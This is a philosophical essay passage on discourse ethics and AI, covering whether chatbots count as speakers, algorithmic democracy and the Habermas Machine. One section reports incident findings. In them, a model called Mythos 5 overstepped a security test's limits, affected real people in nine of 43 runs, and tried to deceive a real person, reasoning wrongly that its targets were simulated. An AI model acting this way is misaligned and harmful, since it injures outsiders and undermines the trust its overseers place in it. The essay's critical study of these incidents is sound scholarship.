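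Coeckelbergh and Gunkel dispute that meaning needs a speaker who understands. Their earlier article *ChatGPT* (2023) uses the example of a dictionary, which explains words only through other words. They follow the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a sign gets its meaning from its differences from other signs. Readers then make sense of a text for themselves. People understand the *Iliad*, for example, although nobody knows who composed it or whether it was one person. In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel applies this to the complaint that a model without a body cannot know what "chair" stands for. He replies that the complaint may be true, but the text still means something to its readers, as human writing does when its author is absent.

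Gunkel also finds the complaint in Plato, whose Socrates says that written words seem intelligent but only repeat themselves when questioned. This comparison helps Gunkel more than he notices, because Plato's reason for distrusting writing doesn't apply to a chatbot, which does answer when questioned.

In the moral part of their case, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel want to begin with ethics rather than first finding out what a thing really is and then deciding how to treat it. They argue that people draw the boundary of the moral community, usually in advance, and so should answer for where they put it. Anyone who excludes a speaker by appealing to a hidden inner reality should explain how they know about it, which Cortina doesn't do in her argument about autonomy.

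Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's account of meaning does not settle whether anyone answers for a text, which is the question in discourse ethics. A pharmacist can understand a forged prescription but still needs to know whether a doctor issued it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel cite Michel Foucault's view that modern societies gave texts authors so that somebody would be responsible for them, and they expect this role to disappear. For a patient misinformed by a chatbot, Foucault's observation is a good reason to keep somebody responsible. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel point out that large companies decide which texts a model includes, and they call for democratic discussion of what is acceptable, but that discussion needs participants who answer for what they say.

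Cortina replies that the line between subjects and objects blurred long ago, since some Latin American constitutions recognise the rights of rivers and lakes. This is a significant concession, because if a river can have rights without being able to argue, "person" and "instrument" are not the only categories. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) proposes another, the "techno-semiotic machine", for a system that is neither a human mind nor an inert tool and that reactivates the genres and patterns of argument stored in human writing. A model could belong to that category without being a partner in dialogue.

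Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are right that producing speech is no longer exclusive to humans. Cortina can still appeal to the passage she quotes from Aristotle, in which he claims that only human beings have a sense of the just and the unjust, and that they use speech to make these clear. But she would then need a way to tell who has this sense other than by listening to what they say.

### Looking for a criterion beyond speech

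Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, starts from Habermas's idea that each validity claim rests on a relation to a world. Truth concerns the objective world, rightness the social world that speakers share, and truthfulness the speaker's inner world. Monti argues that a language model has none of these relations. It has no experience against which to check a statement, no place among peers and no inner states that its conduct could match. It also cannot revise the rules it operates under. If developers ban a word, he writes, the chatbot can neither use it nor contest the ban. He concludes that models give communicative performances without being communicative agents. He also argues that Floridi's formula has limited use here, because Habermas holds that communicative action is impossible without understanding.

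This improves on Cortina's version because it names particular relations that one can look for. Some of them no longer seem wholly missing. A system that runs a program and reads the result has checked a statement against something outside its training texts. A chatbot can write a competent criticism of a rule that its developers imposed. It can't get the rule changed, but neither can a call-centre worker reading from a script, who is still a person. The requirement of a place among peers is also awkward because people have such a place partly through others' recognition, so those already inside could keep anyone out by refusing to recognise them.

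A speaker's relation to their inner world is the hardest to check. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, recommends asking when words such as "belief" are appropriate, rather than what models are deep down. A word may fit a person but not a chatbot that produces the same remark. He points out that a language model, strictly speaking, is a mathematical function that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. So when a chatbot writes "I promise", it is unclear whether the function, the application or the company has made the promise. If a neighbour borrows a ladder and promises to return it, the owner needs to be able to find the same neighbour next week. Engineers might partly solve this problem for chatbots with lasting memory and a stable identity, but the company would still bear the consequences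 of a broken promise.

Cortina's own criterion is a biological body, which she says an intelligent being needs to situate itself in the world, understand it from within a culture and take a position. Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, calls it discriminatory to deny machines personhood because they lack such a body. He is right if the body matters only because humans have one. There is a better reason to require a body if hunger, pain and death give its owner something to lose. The discourse principle requires the approval of everyone *affected* by a norm, and a being with no interests is not affected. If today's models have no welfare of their own, this would exclude them without circular reasoning. Consciousness would matter for the same reason, but there is no agreed test for it. It also would not be enough for dialogue, since a cow is presumably conscious but cannot argue.

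The choice of criterion for personhood is urgent because some human beings cannot argue. Monti quotes Habermas as saying that people become responsible authors of their actions, the status "definitive of persons as such", only once they can take part in exchanging reasons. A newborn cannot do this yet but can be expected to learn, whereas some people with profound intellectual disabilities never will. If Cortina bases personhood on the ability to argue, she leaves these people unprotected and must count any future machine that argues well enough as a person. If she bases it on having a human body, she protects them but has to explain why species membership should matter so much.

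It would be better to separate having a stake in a decision from being able to argue about it. A newborn has a stake but cannot argue, so others must speak for her. A chatbot may argue well about a clinic's opening hours, though it has no stake in them because it will never need the clinic. This distinction creates a difficulty for Cortina, who reserves dignity for human beings, because animals have a stake too.

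### Deception without intention

Discussing McEwan's Adam, Cortina asks whether a machine could have motives and be capable of treachery, and remarks that history records no disloyal machine. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had overstepped the limits of a security test and tried to deceive a real person outside it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs.

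Cortina can reply that deceiving is not always lying, because she defines lying as asserting the opposite of what one thinks with the intention to deceive. Something can deceive without that intention, as some orchids do when they attract pollinators by resembling female insects. A model might likewise produce a false appearance because training favoured whatever completes the task, and its disloyalty would then be functional, like its autonomy.

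The comparison with orchids is slightly misleading because the model, unlike an orchid, gave reasons for what it did, and they were often bad. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Habermas judges truthfulness by whether speakers' conduct fits what they say, and here it didn't. The mismatch may come from poorly connected processes rather than bad faith, so it doesn't prove an intention to deceive.

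Cortina can therefore still hold that machines are not moral agents, but her remark about disloyalty is no longer reassuring, because someone who relies on a deceptive system suffers the same loss whether or not the system intended to deceive.

### Who decides on ends

*Adela Cortina, en la I Jornada de Ética en la Universidad* reports an October 2026 talk in Cartagena in which Cortina said that AI cannot define worthwhile ends "because it is not intelligent". Whether AI can define them is at least partly an empirical question. A health service could ask a model and a human committee to propose and defend priorities, then have patients and staff judge the proposals without knowing which came from the model. The model might offer only commonplaces, or it might do better than the committee. If it failed, Cortina's reason would not explain why, because she reserves intelligence for human beings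 by definition. An explanation would have to name something the model lacks besides humanity, such as a life that could go well or badly. Cortina might also mean that defining an end involves adopting it as one's own. In that case, good proposals would not be enough to show that AI can define ends, and she would still need to explain what it takes for something to matter to a system.

Cortina doesn't need to win this argument to conclude that people should decide. Discourse ethics supports that conclusion more directly, by requiring that those who will live with a decision be able to accept its consequences. A town wouldn't let a visiting economist set its budget just because she was cleverer than the council. Cortina observes that many proposals for governing AI worldwide call for citizens to deliberate with advice from experts, and that none of these proposals includes machines as participants.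 Citizens could still ask a model for advice and then reject it.

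## Algorithms, democracy and the Spanish-language debate

Citizens need places to argue with one another before they can weigh a machine's advice, and Jesús Conill Sancho thinks AI is damaging those places. In his 2023 article, he distinguishes public reason, the critical exchange of reasons among citizens, from public opinion, which he treats mostly as social pressure. He argues that digital media increase this pressure and weaken public reason.

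### Public opinion and public reason

He takes his account of the pressure from Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German opinion researcher, who defined public opinion as whatever people can say and do in public without fear of isolation. People notice which views are gaining support, and those who expect to win speak up while the rest keep quiet. This makes the winning side look larger than it is and silences still more people. Noelle-Neumann called this the spiral of silence, and it works without a censor. A teacher may think her school's phone ban is a mistake but say nothing at the staff meeting because everyone else seems to support it, while four of her colleagues keep quiet for the same reason.

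Kant wanted every free citizen to be able to raise objections without fear. If a view prevails because its opponents kept quiet, nobody has tested it, and in discourse ethics its popularity is no evidence that it is valid.

According to Conill Sancho, platforms make all this worse. Their algorithms favour posts that draw reactions, and false news draws more reactions than true news. Campaigns to "cancel" people threaten their jobs as well as their reputations. Echo chambers, in which people hear only what they already believe, keep opposing sides from meeting.

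He gives no data on echo chambers, and they fit badly with the spiral of silence. In the spiral, people go quiet because they feel outnumbered, but in an echo chamber everyone agrees with them. People could be loud among allies online and silent at work, but then he would need to explain whether AI aggravates the echo chambers or the silence.

The evidence on echo chambers is weaker than he assumes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for more than 23,000 American users during the 2020 election. After three months they found no detectable change in polarization or the other attitudes they measured, though three months may be too short to undo the effects of ten years of exposure. Hostile content seems to matter more than content from like-minded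 sources. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the X feeds of about 1,250 Americans for ten days. Showing people more or less partisan hostility changed their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

The spiral of silence also has some support, but the effect is small. Jörg Matthes and colleagues (2018) pooled 66 studies and found a correlation of about 0.1 between how much support people think their opinion has and how willing they are to express it. The correlation was no stronger online than offline. These findings don't undermine Conill's distinction between public opinion and public reason, because it concerns what makes a view valid. His claim that AI is tipping the balance needs more evidence than he gives.

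### Reading morality off data

In *Democracia algorítmica*, Patrici Calvo (2019) criticizes proposals to base government on the data people produce by being online. Their promoters think human politicians are too corrupt and emotional. They say a model could gather everyone's preferences, opinions and habits and work out what is good for all. Taking part in politics would then mean little more than supplying data.

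Of Calvo's objections, Conill Sancho singles out false objectivity, impossible neutrality and a new kind of exclusion.

The model largely excludes people who produce little data. Someone who is online all day supplies it constantly, while a pensioner in a mountain village with a poor connection supplies almost none, and the system treats her missing data as indifference. Calvo expects the resulting "common good" to resemble the wishes of well-off men in cities. Statisticians can correct for some of this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but only if they know who is missing.

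He argues that models are not neutral because they reproduce the prejudices in their data and the aims of whoever commissions them. He adds that if human beings are too selfish to govern, as the promoters assume, there is no reason to trust them to design the system that governs instead. This is a good reply, but it is incomplete because an official whose cousin is on the waiting list faces a temptation that someone writing a general rule two years earlier did not.

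The objection to false objectivity is the most fundamental. Calvo uses the word "etification" for the attempt to settle what is morally valid by collecting and processing mass data on what people think and do. His counterexample is the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which stripped German Jews of their rights and which, he writes, passed unanimously and with wide public acceptance. The common good therefore has to be something whose consequences everyone affected could accept in a dialogue as equal as possible, rather than a sum of preferences.

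Calvo's conclusion is right, but his example proves less than he wants. A one-party parliament passed those laws, and their victims had no vote, so the laws did not reflect an honest count of everyone's preferences. Calvo also describes etification as utilitarian, but a utilitarian would have to count the victims' suffering and could condemn the laws without any dialogue. His argument works against treating majority opinion as moral truth. To refute a careful utilitarian, he would need to show why people are owed a say even when someone else has correctly calculated their welfare. In discourse ethics, the reason is that people have a claim to help decide what counts as their welfare.

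### *Algorithmic Democracy*

García-Marzá and Calvo developed this critique into a book, *Algorithmic Democracy* (2024). They define algorithmic democracy as a form of social organisation and government that progressively builds AI into all processes of deliberation, decision-making and institutional design, in the state and in civil society. López González (2025) quotes this definition in his review, *Desafíos Éticos y Políticos de la Democracia Algorítmica*. The definition is so broad that a parliament using software to translate its debates has taken a step towards algorithmic democracy, but the book is mainly concerned with systems that take over from citizens.

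The most striking of these is the virtual politician. Michihito Matsuda, who came third with more than 4,000 votes in a 2018 election in Tama, on the edge of Tokyo, was a man who put a robot on his posters and promised to let AI guide policy. Calvo had already described him as a "robot" when Cortina opened the second chapter of her 2024 book with the same story. The case supports Borrás's (2024) finding in *La colonización algorítmica de la democracia* that the book's virtual politicians are mostly marketing and that its authors exaggerate the impact of AI.

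The idea has since taken official form in Albania. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual "minister" called Diella to oversee public contracts, though the decree left Rama responsible for it. This is still partly marketing, but it also illustrates the danger López González takes from the book, that a virtual politician can make it unclear who must answer for a decision.

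García-Marzá and Calvo are less critical of digital twins, virtual copies of individual citizens that would learn their owners' preferences and take part in politics for them. They see some potential in this "augmented democracy", but warn that it could become a mere simulation. Their own theory gives them reason to be harsher, because a twin can cast the vote its owner would probably have cast without the owner having heard the other side or given anyone a reason.

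The book's account of an artificial public sphere is stronger. As Borrás summarises it, enemies of democracy once tried to control public opinion and can now replace it with an artificial one made by bots. *Opinión pública masiva*, a related article by Saura García and Calvo, extends the argument to synthetic content used by governments, large technology companies and economic powers. This argument supplies the mechanism that Conill's worry lacked, because the spiral of silence depends on which side people *believe* is winning, and a few hundred fluent fake accounts can create that belief cheaply.

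Borrás also objects that the book slightly romanticises public life before algorithms, as though interest groups had not manipulated it then. Conceding this would do little to weaken the book's argument, because manipulation by a newspaper owner violates the discourse principle as much as manipulation by a bot does.

### From explicability to participation

The two philosophers propose as a remedy a dialogic digital ethics, which asks everyone involved in a digital system or affected by it to help decide how it works. García-Marzá (2023) develops this ethics in *Ética digital discursiva* by criticizing the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines rest on four principles: autonomy, preventing harm, justice and explicability. Explicability requires that people can find out how a system reaches its results.

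He complains that the guidelines reduce participation to receiving information. In his view, explicability consists of both transparency and participation, and people should participate at every stage, from the first decision that a system would be useful, through its design, to the assessment of its results. Somebody has to choose what counts as data and how serious an error is, and he wants the people who will bear the consequences to help make those choices.

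He supports this with Kant's principle of publicity, under which an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its guiding rule could not be made public. He concludes that secret algorithms cannot be ethical. That goes too far, because Kant's test applies to the rule. A tax office could publish its policy of random audits without announcing whom it will audit next. Schools likewise keep exam questions secret until the day of the exam, which pupils know and can accept.

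He also misreads an important point in the guidelines. They state that human intervention in every decision cycle of a system is often neither possible nor desirable, meaning that nobody needs to approve each output. He thinks they reject the intervention of *all human beings*, and asks how anyone could trust such a system. But a city could let residents help design its traffic lights without having someone approve every change from red to green. His broader complaint stands, because the guidelines elsewhere only recommend consulting the people affected.

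The book proposes these forums for technology companies as well as public bodies. This follows from García-Marzá's wider theory, which Romero (2026) describes in *Dando razones para justificar la democracia* as a "two-track" democracy of state and civil society. Civil society here includes companies, universities and even football clubs. But a company that hosts a forum can choose its members and ignore its advice. García-Marzá worries about "ethics washing", so he needs to specify when a forum could stop a product.

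Cortina's principles for trustworthy AI largely match the European ones. Martínez-Villa (2026), in *Reseña*, lists five from Cortina's book: beneficence, autonomy and dignity, explicability and accountability, avoiding harm, and promoting a just world. The four European principles omit beneficence, the duty to do good, which García-Marzá finds hard to understand. Cortina added precaution in her interview with Pascual.

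Participation also requires people who are able to take part, and she relies on education to prepare them. She told Pascual that schools should form critical citizens who direct their own lives. She also considers unequal access to AI tools a matter of justice. Education is slow, though, and it puts much of the burden on individuals, who have less power than the companies that test their products on millions of people.

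### An illustration: ranking applicants for public housing

Suppose a city has 200 flats and 3,000 applicants. It buys a program that scores applicants on income, overcrowding, years on the waiting list and how likely they are to pay the rent. The predictions are accurate and the city publishes the formula. One applicant, Rosa, moved to the city last year to escape a violent husband and sleeps on her sister's sofa. She scores badly because she has not waited long and the program counts the sofa as a home.

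Rosa can see exactly why she lost, so the city has met the demand for transparency. Principle D requires more, because it counts a norm as valid only if everyone affected could approve it. Rosa could ask why waiting counts for more than danger, who decided that a sofa is a home, and whether housing meant for the poor should favour people who can pay. Better predictions would answer none of these questions. The city would need to put them to applicants before buying the program, and to give someone the power to change the formula afterwards. Conill Sancho suggests borrowing the philosopher Rainer Forst's idea of a basic right to justification. Under that right, the city would owe Rosa reasons she can dispute, as well as a printout of her score.

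D is less useful once the meeting starts. Those affected include applicants, current tenants, neighbours, taxpayers and people sleeping rough who never applied. If the city counts votes, taxpayers will outvote the applicants, but requiring everyone's agreement gives each person a veto.

Rosa and a man who has waited eleven years in a damp room may understand each other perfectly and still disagree about who should come first, because any ranking of 3,000 people for 200 flats leaves 2,800 without one. They might instead agree on a procedure, such as reserving some flats for emergencies and drawing lots for others. If they can't, the city must vote. Habermas accepts majority decisions as provisional results of a discussion that can resume, but Rosa needs somewhere to live before the discussion resumes.

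Participation also takes time and money. People with two jobs or small children will miss the meetings, so a town hall can repeat the exclusion that Calvo found in online data. The city could pay a panel chosen by lot, but flats may stay empty while it deliberates. García-Marzá replies that no institution ever closes the gap between the "all" of morality and the "all" who take part, and that the ideal lets us judge whether we are moving closer. This is reasonable, but an official with a budget also needs to know how close to the ideal a process must come.

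### The Habermas Machine

AI might reduce some of that cost. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) with a system they named the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a question of British politics, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings and showed the group the leading drafts. Members then criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it.

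The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. When participants compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms as well as to the majority view. The researchers obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to reflect the British population.

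These results count against any general claim that AI weakens public reason, but they are modest. The human mediators were not professionals, and 56 per cent is a narrow majority. The system didn't check facts, and people may agree on a statement because it is vague.

The participants never spoke to one another, which matters to a discourse ethicist. They wrote to a machine, which predicted their preferences and added them up, much as Calvo feared. But the statement then went back to the people it was meant to represent, and their chance to object to it matters more than whether a machine drafted it. In the housing case, such a system could help hundreds of applicants comment on a formula that only a dozen might otherwise discuss, as long as Rosa and the others made the final decision.

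Later research is less encouraging. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI than one run by humans and expected it to be of lower quality. In the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested the political persuasiveness of 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Developers can thus use much the same technology to help people find agreement or to steer them, a difference that corresponds to Habermas's distinction between communicative and strategic action.

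### Innerarity's alternative

Daniel Innerarity, a political philosopher based in the Basque Country and Florence, has less faith in ethics. His *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025) won the Eugenio Trías essay prize. According to Urteaga's *Reseña de Innerarity* (2026), Innerarity thinks the central problem is that people hand more and more decisions to AI. He considers three responses: pausing the technology, subjecting it to ethical codes, or examining it through political criticism. He chooses criticism, but admits that it has shortcomings too.

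Innerarity places algorithmic government in a long history. Modern states have governed through statistics since their beginnings, so he sees continuity with older bureaucracy as well as a break. This history corrects the romantic picture that Borrás found in *Algorithmic Democracy*, since people could also lose out because of a paper form.

Like the Valencians, he prefers deliberation to adding up preferences, and his reason is particularly clear. Recommender systems rely on people's past behaviour, whereas democracy lets people reconsider and even discover what they want. This is also a good argument against digital twins, since a copy trained on someone's past choices cannot account for what that person would have learned by deliberating with others.

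The two approaches differ most over delegation. Innerarity asks when handing over a decision could itself be a form of control. This question suits a world of software agents better than Cortina's rule that a person must make every final decision. A city might keep more control over its housing list by setting strict limits on a program and checking its results than by having a tired official sign 3,000 forms. Innerarity's argument that AI will not take over politics because it is *incapable* of political decisions is weaker, since it makes the case for democracy depend on a limit that engineers may remove. The discourse principle avoids that risk.

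### Visibility and influence

People in several countries read the Valencians. Reviews of the school's recent books have appeared in Spain, Mexico and Portugal. In November 2021 the Argentine foundation ICALA held a colloquium at Río Cuarto on discourse ethics and AI. But it was the fifteenth in a Latin American series on discourse ethics, so its audience already knew the theory. Cortina reaches a wider public through *El País* and her lectures to the Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences. Her 2024 interview with Pascual appeared in Portuguese on a Brazilian site four days after *El País* published it.

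Some of this attention comes from people and journals connected to the Valencian school. López González, who praises *Algorithmic Democracy* in the journal *Isegoría*, works at the same university as the book's authors. *Daimon* (2023) published Conill's and García-Marzá's articles in a section that García-Marzá co-edited, and both sit on the journal's scientific committee with Cortina. The journal asks for anonymised submissions, and such overlaps are common in small fields, but publication there is poor evidence that the ideas have persuaded outsiders.

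Other evidence is stronger. Romero, at Salamanca, credits García-Marzá with bringing Apel into democratic theory in Spain and Latin America. Borrás, at the Barcelona research centre CIDOB, engaged seriously with the book and disagreed with it. CIDOB's collection *Desigualdad algorítmica* (2025) includes Saura García and Calvo's article and one by Innerarity, and *Algorithms, politics and the problem of the transformation of democracy* cites Calvo's 2019 article. Martínez-Villa, writing in Mexico, recommends Cortina's book warmly but mostly summarises it.

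None of the reviewers names a government or company that has changed a system because of the school's work. The clearest link to policy is the 2018 AI strategy of the Valencian regional government, which has funded the school's research. García-Marzá quotes the strategy's promise of "more objective" decisions from algorithms free of personal subjectivity, reflecting a belief that he and his colleagues criticize.
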